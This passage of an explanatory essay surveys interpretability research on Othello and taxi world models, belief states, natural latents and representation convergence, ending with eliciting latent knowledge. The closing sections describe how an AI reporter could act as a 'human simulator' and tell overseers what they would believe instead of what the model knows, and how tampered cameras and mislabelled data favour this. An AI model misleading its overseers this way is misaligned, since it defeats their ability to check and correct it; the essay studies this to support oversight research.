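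Linear directions also made the board easier to edit. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding one vector to the activation at each layer. The model then made 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit and 0.12 with the earlier method. Both kinds of probe read the board accurately and supported successful edits, so researchers could not have learned from either test that black and white were the wrong terms for describing the model. To discover that, someone had to look closely at how one neuron affected the output and know the rules well enough to recognise what it was detecting.

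In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report accuracies of up to 99% in what they call unsupervised grounding, and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board. This agreement makes it less likely that the board representation is an artefact of a particular architecture or probe.

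### States that allow the same moves

Unlike a recoding, a coarser grouping loses information, but a model can often perform well without it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a simplified version of Connect-4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. Suppose each column holds six discs. A board with three discs in the first column and a board with five there allow the same next moves, as long as no other column is full. The difference appears only when players drop two more discs into the first column, because the second disc is legal on one board and illegal on the other. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

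A test of single moves therefore can't distinguish a model that tracks the board from one that treats most boards as the same. Vafa and colleagues tested longer sequences. A model that tracks the state should allow the same continuations after any two sequences that lead to the same state, and should allow at least one different continuation after two that lead to different states. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on taxi routes through Manhattan and then applied this test to them. Each route gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions.

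The models proposed a legal turn almost every time, and probes could apparently decode the taxi's location. But the models often failed the sequence tests. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. Forced detours sharply reduced the models' ability to find a route. The researchers concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

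In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed a way to see which states a model treats as alike. They give every state a random label of 0 or 1, train the model further on a few labelled examples, and check its predictions for other inputs. They repeat this with many labellings. The model should always make the same prediction for inputs that lead to the same state, and should often make different predictions for inputs that lead to different states. For Othello, the models tended to generalise according to the set of legal next moves instead of the full board.

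This seems to conflict with the linear probe that read nearly every square of the board. A study of the taxi models shows how a network can keep the exact state and still group states by their legal moves. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the most accurate taxi model, which was trained on random walks and which they call TaxiGPT. For each intersection, they subtracted the average activation when the taxi was elsewhere from the average when it was there, which gave them 4,516 directions. In the best layer, they could decode 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy on held-out data.

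The model has to fit these directions into activations of 1,600 numbers, so the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Intersections with the same legal next moves tend to have similar directions. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections by their legal next moves, which produced 104 groups, and averaged the directions in each group. For 91% of intersections, the direction was more similar to its own group's average than to any other group's. Intersections close together on the map also had similar directions, but the effect was weaker.

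Suppose TaxiGPT represented each intersection with only two numbers, using (4, 1) and (4, −1) for two intersections where the taxi can go north or east, and (−4, 1) for one where it can go south or west. The first number gives the legal moves, and the second separates intersections that share them. A disturbance that changes (4, 1) to (4, −1) makes the model represent the wrong intersection, but its next move is still legal. Legal moves group the intersections coarsely, with about 43 in an average group, and the model also keeps the finer variable that separates intersections within a group.

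If Othello-GPT arranged boards in a similar way, the two Othello results would be compatible. A probe trained on many labelled positions could detect the small differences between boards with the same legal moves, while a model retrained on a few examples would generalise based on the large differences between groups of such boards. The taxi experiments do not test this explanation for Othello.

TaxiGPT also contains a compass, a circular pattern in its activations that represents the direction from the current intersection to the destination. This is a coarser grouping too, because many pairs of intersection and destination have the same direction between them. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the compass, the taxi still made legal moves but struggled to reach distant destinations. A probe for the destination's exact location would have missed that the model steers using the direction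 to it.

Their paper also disputes the 2024 conclusion, arguing that TaxiGPT had an accurate map but lost track of its position. The model made an illegal move on 8.5% of its rides between distant points, although the researchers could read its position from the activations with 99% accuracy. Most training rides had started much closer to their destination. Late in a long ride, when the destination was still far away, the signal for the true intersection weakened, and the overlapping direction for another intersection could outweigh it. In one common type of error, removing this interference cut the probability the model gave to illegal moves by 80%.

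Beckmann and colleagues also inspected 146 pairs of routes from the test that compares continuations. The activations at the end of both routes indicated the correct shared intersection in every pair, including 94 pairs that had failed the test. The failures came later, during difficult continuations. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already changed the routes in this evaluation so that they would not require longer planning than the training routes did.

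The disagreement is partly about what counts as having a map. Vafa and colleagues judge this by the routes a model generates, so an illegal turn counts against the model whatever caused it. Their finding that the models are fragile still holds. The internal evidence is also stronger for intersections than for the streets that join them. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction for an intersection and gave the model a move, the correct next intersection responded most strongly for 76.6% of the streets they tested. They could run these tests because they had the street map and knew which intersections to look for.

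### Probabilities instead of facts

The list of moves in an Othello game determines the board, so a model can in principle work out the exact state. But in many environments the observations leave the state uncertain, so the best a predictor can do is give each possible state a probability. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner can't see the door but has a sensor that detects draughts. The sensor registers a draught 80% of the time when the door is open and 20% of the time when it is closed. Between readings, there is a 10% chance that somebody opens a closed door or closes an open one. The robot starts with a 50% probability that the door is open. After one draught, Bayes' rule gives

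0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

Before the next reading the door may have changed, which lowers the probability to 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second draught raises it to

0.74 × 0.8 / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) = 0.92

If the sensor registers no draught the second time, the probability falls to 0.42 instead. For any number of states, the same rule is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

η is the row of current probabilities and x is the new observation. The entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that the environment moves from state i to state j and produces x. Multiplying by the column of ones, **1**, adds up the results, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to one.

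A belief state can make an ordinary probe misleading. When the robot has recorded exactly one draught, the door is open 80% of the time and closed 20% of the time. If the robot has received no other information, its activation is the same in both cases, so a probe trained to predict whether the door is open can be right at most 80% of the time in these cases. A researcher might blame these errors on a poor world model, even though the network has extracted all the information the sensor provides.

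Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in small transformers in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained the transformers on sequences from artificial generators with known hidden states, so they could calculate the correct belief after every sequence. One generator, Mess3, has three hidden states and produces three symbols. A belief about the three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state and the centre represents equal probabilities. Each new symbol moves the belief to another point according to the update rule. Because the same few updates apply repeatedly, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

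The transformer was trained only to predict the next symbol, yet a linear probe from the 64 numbers in its final activation to the three probabilities closely reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when Shai and colleagues fitted the probe on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the probe mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal is unlikely to be an artefact of the fitting procedure.

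Shai and colleagues used another generator to test whether the model keeps information that it doesn't need for predicting the next symbol. The generator produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the belief must still record the first bit because the third depends on it. Distances between the beliefs decoded from the model matched distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between the correct predictions of the next symbol.

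No single layer of this model contained the whole belief state. The researchers recovered it only when they joined the activations of all the layers, so a probe on any one layer would have suggested that the model lacked it. The encoding might also have been nonlinear, since someone else had hand-built a transformer that solves this task without representing the beliefs linearly. The theory of optimal prediction does not guarantee the linear encoding that training produced.

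These results show that beliefs are decodable, but Shai and colleagues did not test whether the model uses them to calculate later beliefs. The update rule is also hard for a transformer to implement, because each belief depends on the one before, while attention, the part of the network that gathers information from earlier positions, processes all positions in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention in single-layer transformers trained on Mess3 gets around this by adding a separate correction for each earlier symbol, as if that symbol were the only evidence, and giving older symbols less weight.

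For the robot's two draughts, this method starts at 0.50. The latest draught alone would raise the probability of an open door to 0.80, so it adds 0.30. The earlier draught alone would now imply 0.74, so it adds 0.24. The total is 1.04, which is impossible for a probability, while the correct belief is 0.92. In the trained transformers, the activations just after attention formed a fractal that fitted this additive rule and differed from the pattern of correct beliefs. The next stage, an MLP, then turned this fractal into the correct pattern. Piotrowski and colleagues could predict the attention weights and the intermediate pattern in detail, which explains part of the mechanism that the earlier study had left open. Their work also shows that the variable researchers find can depend on where in the network they look.

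The generators in the 2024 study had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. A language model would need to track far more possible states than there are numbers in its activations. It would therefore have to compress its beliefs, and nobody knows which parts it would keep. Researchers also can't calculate the correct beliefs for ordinary text, so they would need methods that don't start from a known generator to find belief states there.

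### What would show that a variable has no counterpart

If researchers can't translate a model's representation into their own variables, that is only weak evidence that the model uses a variable unfamiliar to them. In 2022, linear probes for black and white pieces failed on a model trained on Othello because the model tracked whether each piece belonged to the player about to move, so the sign for black and white flipped on alternate moves. The failure might have suggested a more exotic encoding of the board. A representation can also look untranslatable if it encodes a probability distribution over states and the researcher expects a single value.

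The definition requires two situations that agree on every listed variable, on the context and on the probabilities of the listed variables, but differ in the model's variable. Othello-GPT meets this condition if the list contains only the current contents of the squares. Nanda and colleagues found that the model also represents which discs the latest move flipped. Different last moves can lead to the same board, so the board doesn't determine this variable. The model also uses the variable. When the researchers subtracted the "flipped" direction for one disc, the model made 0.49 errors per position relative to the altered board, compared with 1.69 without the edit. They describe the encoding as unexpected, but once they had thought of it, they could name it in a word and calculate it from the moves, so a longer list could have included it.

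From about the middle of the game, the same model often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe can read the whole board correctly, so it must sometimes rely on something other than the complete board state. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler features may be enough when few squares are empty, such as whether an empty square is surrounded by the player's own discs. These features would also be easy to describe, but the researchers had not established which ones the model uses.

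In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, researchers trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets from their past positions, and it did so accurately even for solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet. Its force predictions were inaccurate, and a search for formulas that fit them produced laws that did not resemble Newton's. One could take this to mean that the model predicts orbits using some quantity unknown to physics.

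Vafa and colleagues favour the explanation that the model learned a collection of rules for particular cases rather than one unfamiliar law, because the formulas changed with the sample of solar systems. Accurate prediction also doesn't require a concept of force, since Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. The experiment measured how the model adapts to a new task and did not search its activations, so the model could represent force without using it during the extra training.

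To show convincingly that a model has a variable they have not listed, researchers would need to find a direction inside the network whose value varies consistently between situations that match on every listed variable. They would then need to show that flexible functions of the listed variables, including earlier states and probabilities, cannot predict this value on new data. Editing the value should also change the output in a specific way that they predicted beforehand. An effect on the output would not be enough, because interference between overlapping directions in TaxiGPT also changes the model's moves without representing anything about the city. The evidence would be stronger if separately trained networks developed the same variable, as the seven Othello models did with features of the board.

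None of these experiments reports a variable that passes all the tests. Even passing them all would show only that a variable has no counterpart on the researchers' list of concepts. Someone could later propose a concept that determines its value, as happened with the flipped discs, and no finite search can rule that out.

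## When a model's variables can be translated into human ones

Under some conditions, researchers can prove that any model that accounts for the data in a certain way must contain enough information to work out a given human variable. They need those conditions because accurate prediction alone does not determine which variables a model uses. They cannot prove that a model's variable lacks a human counterpart.

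Two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions with completely different internal structures. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised this problem, called indeterminacy. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when translation is still possible between two parties whose theories differ in this way, such as a person and an AI.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner has two draught sensors and the door is open half the time. Each sensor independently registers a draught 80% of the time when the door is open and 20% of the time when it is closed, so the two agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. One model represents the door and predicts both readings from it. Another has no variable for the door and instead gives the first reading a 50% chance of being a draught and the second a 68% chance of matching the first. Both models give each matching pair of readings a probability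 of 34% and each mismatched pair 16%, so sensor data cannot distinguish between them. But nobody can work out the door's state from the second model's only variable, the first reading, because there is still a 20% chance that the door is closed when that sensor registers a draught.

### Translations that fit equally well

Even when a translation exists, the data may not show which one is right. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call a model interpretable to a person if two routes always lead to the same answer. On one route, the model works out the answer and somebody translates it. On the other, somebody translates the model's inputs and the person works out the answer. If m is the model's reasoning, h the person's and τ the translation, this means

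τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x

One example is a model that decides whether a digit is even, using internal concepts labelled in Latin. Given a zero, it switches on "unum" (one), switches off "nulla" (zero) and correctly answers "par" (even). The two labels are swapped, but the model's concepts match the human ones if "unum" is translated as "zero" and "nulla" as "one".

In this case a person can detect the swap, because the dictionary translation would lead them to answer "odd". They couldn't detect it in a more symmetrical task, such as one where the model receives two digits, each zero or one, and reports whether they are the same. Swapping zero and one throughout leaves all four answers unchanged, so the dictionary translation and the reversed one both fit every answer the model gives. Barbiero and colleagues say the right translation is then not identifiable without additional information.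 They suggest using a probe to match each concept to its closest human equivalent and then correcting the labels. That works for digits, which people can recognise, but it requires labels that researchers lack for variables they cannot measure.

### What natural latents guarantee

Wentworth and Lorell consider two parties who give the same probabilities to two parts of the data, X₁ and X₂. This condition is agreement on observables. Each party also has a latent variable Λ that explains everything the two parts have in common, a condition called mediation:

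P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

Once Λ is known, in other words, one part gives no further information about the other. A variable Λ′ is redundant if either part alone is enough to work it out:

Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A natural latent is a variable that is both a mediator and redundant. Temperature is approximately a natural latent. Let X₁ and X₂ be the positions and velocities of the particles in two distant regions of a sealed box of gas at equilibrium. X₁ and X₂ each give almost the same estimate of the temperature, so temperature is approximately redundant. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about one region from the details of the other, so temperature is also approximately a mediator.

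The first theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. The proof is short for discrete variables. Given a value of the mediator Λ, let p be the probability that the redundant variable Λ′ equals some value a. Λ′ equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), so each of them also equals a with probability p. They are independent given Λ, so the probability that both equal a is p². But they are always equal to each other, so this probability is also p. Therefore p = p², and p must be 0 or 1. This holds for every a, so Λ determines Λ′.

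A model of the gas therefore doesn't need a variable for temperature. It might track the total energy, or every particle in one region. If what it tracks accounts for everything the two regions have in common, researchers can calculate the temperature from it.

The second theorem identifies when a person can count on such a translation. If the person's latent mediates, it is guaranteed to be a function of the model's latent, whichever mediator the model uses, exactly when the person's latent is natural. The first theorem shows that being natural is enough. It is also necessary because the model could use X₁ as its latent, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. X₁ alone must then determine the person's latent. The model could equally use X₂, so X₂ alone must determine it too, and being determined by each alone is redundancy. The theorem has to assume that the person's latent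 mediates because, as a reader noted in the discussion of the online version of *Natural Latents*, a constant is also a function of every possible latent but carries no information.

The two draught sensors fail this test. The door mediates between the readings, but neither reading determines whether the door is open, and the second model used the first reading as its latent. Longer recordings solve the problem. If the door doesn't move while each sensor takes 25 readings, the majority of one sensor's readings is wrong only about once in 2,700 cases. The door is then approximately a natural latent over the two sets of readings, and any model that accounts for what the sets have in common almost always determines the door's state. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations into large parts for this reason.

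Their results allow for such approximations. They measure errors in bits of entropy, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Let ε_med be the information that the two parts share beyond what the mediator explains, and ε_red the most uncertainty about the redundant variable that remains after seeing one part. Then the uncertainty that remains after seeing the mediator is limited by

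H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell apply this to a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Somebody flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (the side that came up more often), and then flips it another 1,000 times. The flips are independent once the bias is known, so ε_med is zero. The two batches almost always have the same median unless the coin is nearly fair, and knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that median. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero and the limit falls to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

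The guarantee holds in only one direction. The bias almost determines the median, but it can't be recovered from the median, because biases of 0.6 and 0.9 both nearly always produce a majority of heads. Likewise, if a human variable is natural and the model's latents mediate, the human variable is a function of the model's latents, but the model's own variables may not be functions of the human ones. For example, the model might track the temperature together with the position of one particular particle, which can't be worked out from the temperature. The reverse translation requires the model's variable to be natural too, and the person's latents to mediate.

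If both variables are natural over the same parts, each is a function of the other, so they can differ only in how they label their values, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The theorem establishes that a translation exists but doesn't identify it, so the labelling problem with "unum" and "nulla" remains. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the two parties still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

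### When the guarantee does not apply

People and models rarely make exactly the same predictions, and a model that knows more than people do will disagree with them in important cases. Suppose people think two thermometers always show the same temperature, while the model has learned that one of them drifts. The reading is then redundant according to people's predictions but not according to the model's. Wentworth and Lorell explain in the discussion of the online version that the theorems tolerate small errors in mediation and redundancy, but not always small disagreements about observables. They say that another version of the theory, based on an idealised predictor called Solomonoff induction, does tolerate such disagreements. If the guarantee held more generally despite small disagreements, it would cover any subject on which a superhuman model predicts only slightly better than people.

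The parties also need to divide the data in the same way. Suppose somebody divides the gas into the positions and the velocities of all its particles, instead of into two regions. The particles of an ideal gas spread evenly through the box at any temperature, so their positions can't be used to infer the temperature. Although the gas hasn't changed, temperature is no longer redundant, because it can be inferred only from the velocities.

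Some data has no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent once that shared value is known. All four pairs of single draught readings are possible, so the only function of one reading that always matches a function of the other is a constant. Knowing a constant does not make the readings independent, so it cannot account for the sensors agreeing 68% of the time. People may also care about something that no ordinary sensor can detect, such as whether a thief has replaced a diamond with a perfect copy.

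Many other variables remain uncertain even when someone sees all the data. For these, Wentworth and Lorell have studied a weaker form of redundancy, in which either part of the data reveals as much about the latent as both parts together but may not determine its value. They announced a proof that whenever a latent approximately meets this weaker condition, another latent approximately meets the stronger one. According to the online version, the proof has a fatal flaw, so whether the result holds is still unknown.

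Even when a translation is guaranteed to exist, it may be too complicated for a practical probe. For example, a network's activation might list the velocities of the particles in one region. Temperature depends on the average of the squared velocities. At any temperature, a particle is as likely to be moving left as right, so no weighted sum of the velocities is correlated with temperature. A linear probe would therefore fail, but a probe that could square its inputs would succeed. If the network stored the velocities in encrypted form, the temperature would still be a function of the activation, but no practical probe could learn it.

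Finding the mediator inside the network can also be hard. In a transformer, information from earlier text reaches later predictions through activations at many layers and positions, so a single activation may contain only part of the mediator. When asked about uses in AI safety, Wentworth and Lorell replied that anyone trying to apply this work directly to large language models was "probably very deeply confused". Researchers can use the theorems to decide which human variables are worth looking for, but the theorems don't provide a decoder.

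### Do networks learn the same variables?

Wentworth and Lorell also expect many systems to represent natural latents even when nothing requires them to. A natural latent contains the least information that still explains what the parts of the data have in common, so it should be useful to a network with limited capacity. This argument is intuitive and has not been proved. If it is right, separately trained networks should develop similar representations, and researchers have looked for such similarities.

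*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reported that as vision models and language models grow, they measure the distances between items in increasingly similar ways. The paper proposed that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compared to Plato's ideal reality. Its main test used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each one, the test compared the ten images that the vision model represented most similarly to the image with the ten captions that the language model represented most similarly to its caption. The score was the share of image-caption pairs that appeared in both lists, so three matches out of ten gave 0.3. The average score was higher for more capable language models.

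Part of the apparent convergence came from the size of the networks. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that wider networks can look more similar by chance because their activations contain more numbers. Deeper networks can too, because they have more pairs of layers in which to find a good match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions, repeated the whole analysis, and counted only the similarity that exceeded the shuffled results.

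Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For linear CKA, a measure of how well the overall geometry matches, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which items they place close together, but not in the distances between those items.

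You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that this comparison changed two things at once, because the local measure ignored distances and the global ones did not. They devised a global measure that also ignores distances. It connects all the items with links of the shortest possible total length and counts how many links two models share. Agreement on the links also survived the correction and generally rose with model ability. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to match, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain such differences by arranging the criteria for similarity in a single mathematical structure.

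*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that we can't judge whether networks converge without specifying what we are comparing and which differences to ignore. Translation depends on whether one network's variable is a function of another's. If two networks represent the same inputs as neighbours, that is only indirect evidence of such a function.

Agreement about neighbours is weaker evidence still if the neighbours are not very similar. In a collection of 1,024 images, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be quite different from it because the collection contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) expanded the collection to 15 million. A vision model could then find a car in the same pose, while a language model found a caption about the same make of car in any pose. The agreement score between vision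 and language models for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the expanded collections, so a larger collection does not by itself eliminate agreement.

The score between vision and language stayed stable only when Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the collection. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the earlier studies had measured agreement on broad categories. Koepke and colleagues say they would expect such agreement from overlapping internet data. They also gave the language models longer captions, in case short ones left out too much detail. Agreement improved until captions reached 100 to 250 words, then levelled off well below the agreement between models of the same kind. In the original test with 1,024 images, recent language models that did better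 on reasoning benchmarks no longer matched the vision model more closely.

These studies covered images, videos and text, but not the effects of actions. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict what happens after an action in five simulated environments, such as a maze and a table with a rope. The networks had the same design, but each received its images through a different frozen vision model. Similarity was usually lower between the newly trained predictors than between the vision models that fed them, and it often rose again with further training, so it did not come only from the vision models. The researchers could also join layers from two trained predictors with a small adapter and still plan successfully with several of the combinations, although the adapter, like a flexible probe, may account for some of this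 success.

Only the predictor that used ResNet, an older type of vision model, stayed different from the others. Li, Ma and colleagues attribute this to ResNet's architecture. But this predictor also performed worst in four of the five environments. Because the hypothesis concerns only capable models, the result does not clearly count against it.

Convergence would not establish what a representation refers to, either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes this objection on philosophical grounds. In the example of the two digits, if one network uses 1 for the digit one and another uses 1 for the digit zero, their internal structures match perfectly although the values have opposite meanings. The evidence so far supports looking for broad human categories in new models, but it is less helpful for finer distinctions, where networks trained on different kinds of data disagree and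 variables without a human name may be more likely.

### New words for a model's concepts

If no existing word describes a useful variable in a model, people could coin one. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues for this because familiar labels can mislead. Researchers who find something resembling sentiment in a model may call it "sentiment" and overlook systematic differences from the human concept. A new label such as "sentiment_M" would remind them that they still have to discover what it means. People can also use a new word in ordinary sentences to ask the model about the concept.

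In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a language model new words. A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers added an embedding for a new word and collected example responses that showed a concept, such as flattery. They then trained only that embedding, so that using the word in a prompt led to responses like the examples. The rest of the network stayed the same, so the word had to work through what the model had already learned. They used new words to control flattery, incorrect answers, response length and some more complex concepts, and they could train several words together.

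They then asked the model what the words meant. It described a word for incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". A model's account of itself can be wrong, so they devised a check called plug-in evaluation, in which they put the description into the prompt and measured whether it produced the intended kind of response. For example, if the description of a word for flattery does not make the responses more flattering, it does not capture what the word does.

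This check can also approve descriptions that people would not understand. The researchers had trained one new word to produce single-sentence answers, and the model offered "lack" as a synonym. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) reports that adding "Give me a lack answer" to questions did make the responses much shorter. But "lack" would not tell a person that the new word means "short". Hewitt and colleagues call such expressions machine-only synonyms.

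In these experiments, the researchers also chose examples to fit concepts they already had, such as flattery and length. To name a variable that is new to people, they would have to choose examples based on the model's activations, for instance by collecting texts that strongly activate an unlabelled direction. They could then show people some of these texts and the model's description of the word, and ask them to predict which new texts would activate the same direction. A description like "lack" would probably fail that test.

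## When the model knows things its overseers cannot check

Researchers may have a clear name for a variable but no way to find out its value. For example, a guard watching a camera feed understands the sentence "the diamond is still in the vault", but can't tell whether it is true if a thief has tampered with the camera. The guard is an overseer, meaning a person or process that labels, grades or checks what a model does. If the model can infer that the picture is false, it has information the overseer lacks, and nobody can label its activations for a probe.

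*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines this gap by the information each party has when it makes a decision. A variable is observable for a party that receives its value directly, and latent for every other party, which can at best infer it. Neptune's position was latent for the astronomers who calculated it from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. It became observable for Johann Galle in September 1846, when he saw the planet through a telescope about one degree from the calculated position.

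Two parties can also draw different inferences from the same observations. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that sends its operator everything it receives from a camera and a laser scanner. The sizes and shapes of nearby objects are latent for both, but the drone may estimate them well from the scanner's data, in which the operator sees only a cloud of points. These variables matter for oversight because they are latent for the person asking, whether or not they are latent for the model. The problem of getting a model to report its beliefs about such variables is called eliciting latent knowledge.

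### Predictions that time will check

An overseer will eventually learn some of the things that only the model knows now. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's network predicts what its draught sensor will register in ten seconds. A researcher can decode this prediction from the activations and compare it with the reading ten seconds later. Repeating this thousands of times gives labels for training a probe and held-out cases for testing it, without human judgment. If the decoded value is wrong, the researcher can check the prediction in the network's output to find out whether the error came from the decoder or the network.

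Whether the door is open is a hidden state. The network may infer a 92% probability that it is open, and the recording may end without anyone having looked. The researcher can still test the consequences, since an open door should cause more draughts than a closed one. But this works only if the possible states lead to different observations. If a faulty sensor produces the same readings as an open door, the researcher cannot tell which of the two the decoder should report, however much sensor data they collect.

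A correct prediction can be evidence about a hidden state. If a network correctly predicts readings that only a faulty sensor would produce, something in its computation must reflect the fault. The best-known account of eliciting latent knowledge starts from such a prediction.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond from thieves. The machinery is too complicated for people, so an AI system operates it. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the footage so far from the vault's camera to predict the video that the camera would show next if the system took a given sequence of actions. The system runs the predictor on many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people.

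Some plans look good on video but end badly. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a copy, and another might make the camera show an old picture of it. The predictor forecasts the video correctly in both cases, which it could hardly do unless its computation reflected the swap or the tampering. A person who could get an honest answer to "Is the diamond still in the room?" would reject both plans without understanding how they worked. Extra cameras would help too, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a more capable system might find plans that look good on all of them.

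They therefore add a reporter, an extra output that answers questions from the predictor's internal computation. The obvious way to train it is easy-to-hard generalisation, which means training it on cases that people can label and hoping it also answers correctly on cases they can't. For example, people could label videos in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is blatant. The reporter might then learn to answer truthfully in general.

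The reporter might learn to be a direct translator, which states what the model believes, or a human simulator, which states what a human observer would conclude. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point that holds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the room. The simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor and works out what a person would conclude from them. The two reporters agree on every case that people can judge correctly. But if the diamond is gone and the camera shows an old picture of it, the translator answers "no" when asked whether the diamond is in the room, while the simulator answers "yes".

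Christiano and colleagues argue that training may not find the translator, even though it seems simpler than the simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human ones. But that dictionary gets longer as the predictor gets more detailed. If the predictor tracks atoms, translating from atoms to "how many people are in the room" could be more complicated than modeling how people think.

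They found a penalty on computing time more promising, because the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, whereas the simulator must redo a person's reasoning for each question. But if imitating human reasoning takes little enough computation, the penalty can again favour the simulator. They also considered penalising a reporter that relies on the last steps of the predictor's computation, where the finished video appears. However, if a thief disables the camera before deciding whether to steal anything, the predictor can work out what people will believe before it works out what will happen.

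These counterexamples were chosen to show that a method could fail, and they don't indicate how often it would. The paper's goal was a method that works however the model thinks, which is a much stricter requirement than working on the models people actually train. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%.

### Labels record what people believe

A supervised probe is a small reporter, and it faces the same choice. Suppose people watch 1,000 videos from the vault and label each one "there" or "gone":

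| What happened | Videos | Label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place and visible | 600 | there | there | there |
| A thief took it and the pedestal is visibly empty | 370 | gone | gone | gone |
| A thief took it and left a convincing copy | 30 | there | gone | there |

The labels are wrong in the last row, which is 3% of the videos. The simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator matches 970. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it favours the simulator. Collecting more videos of the same kind wouldn't help, because each would still match the same percentage of labels. A held-out test wouldn't help either, because the same people label the held-out videos and the simulator would score higher there too.

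If the 30 wrong labels are removed, both reporters match all 970 that remain. The labels are then no basis for choosing between them, and training produces whichever one the optimiser happens to reach.

The errors favour the simulator only because people's mistakes about convincing copies are predictable from the video, so a model that predicts people well can learn them. If the labellers had instead pressed the wrong button on 30 random videos, a simulator could not have predicted them, and both reporters would have scored 97%.

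Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the damage from wrong labels. Labellers could abstain when in doubt, an AI critic could point out how they might be mistaken, and researchers could re-examine any label that has an unusually large influence on the trained reporter. Suppose these steps remove 28 of the 30 wrong labels. The translator then matches 970 of 972, or 99.8%. The simulator still scores higher, but the difference is so small that a modest tendency for training to produce translators could outweigh it. Researchers would have to know that this tendency exists, and they can't learn that from the labels.

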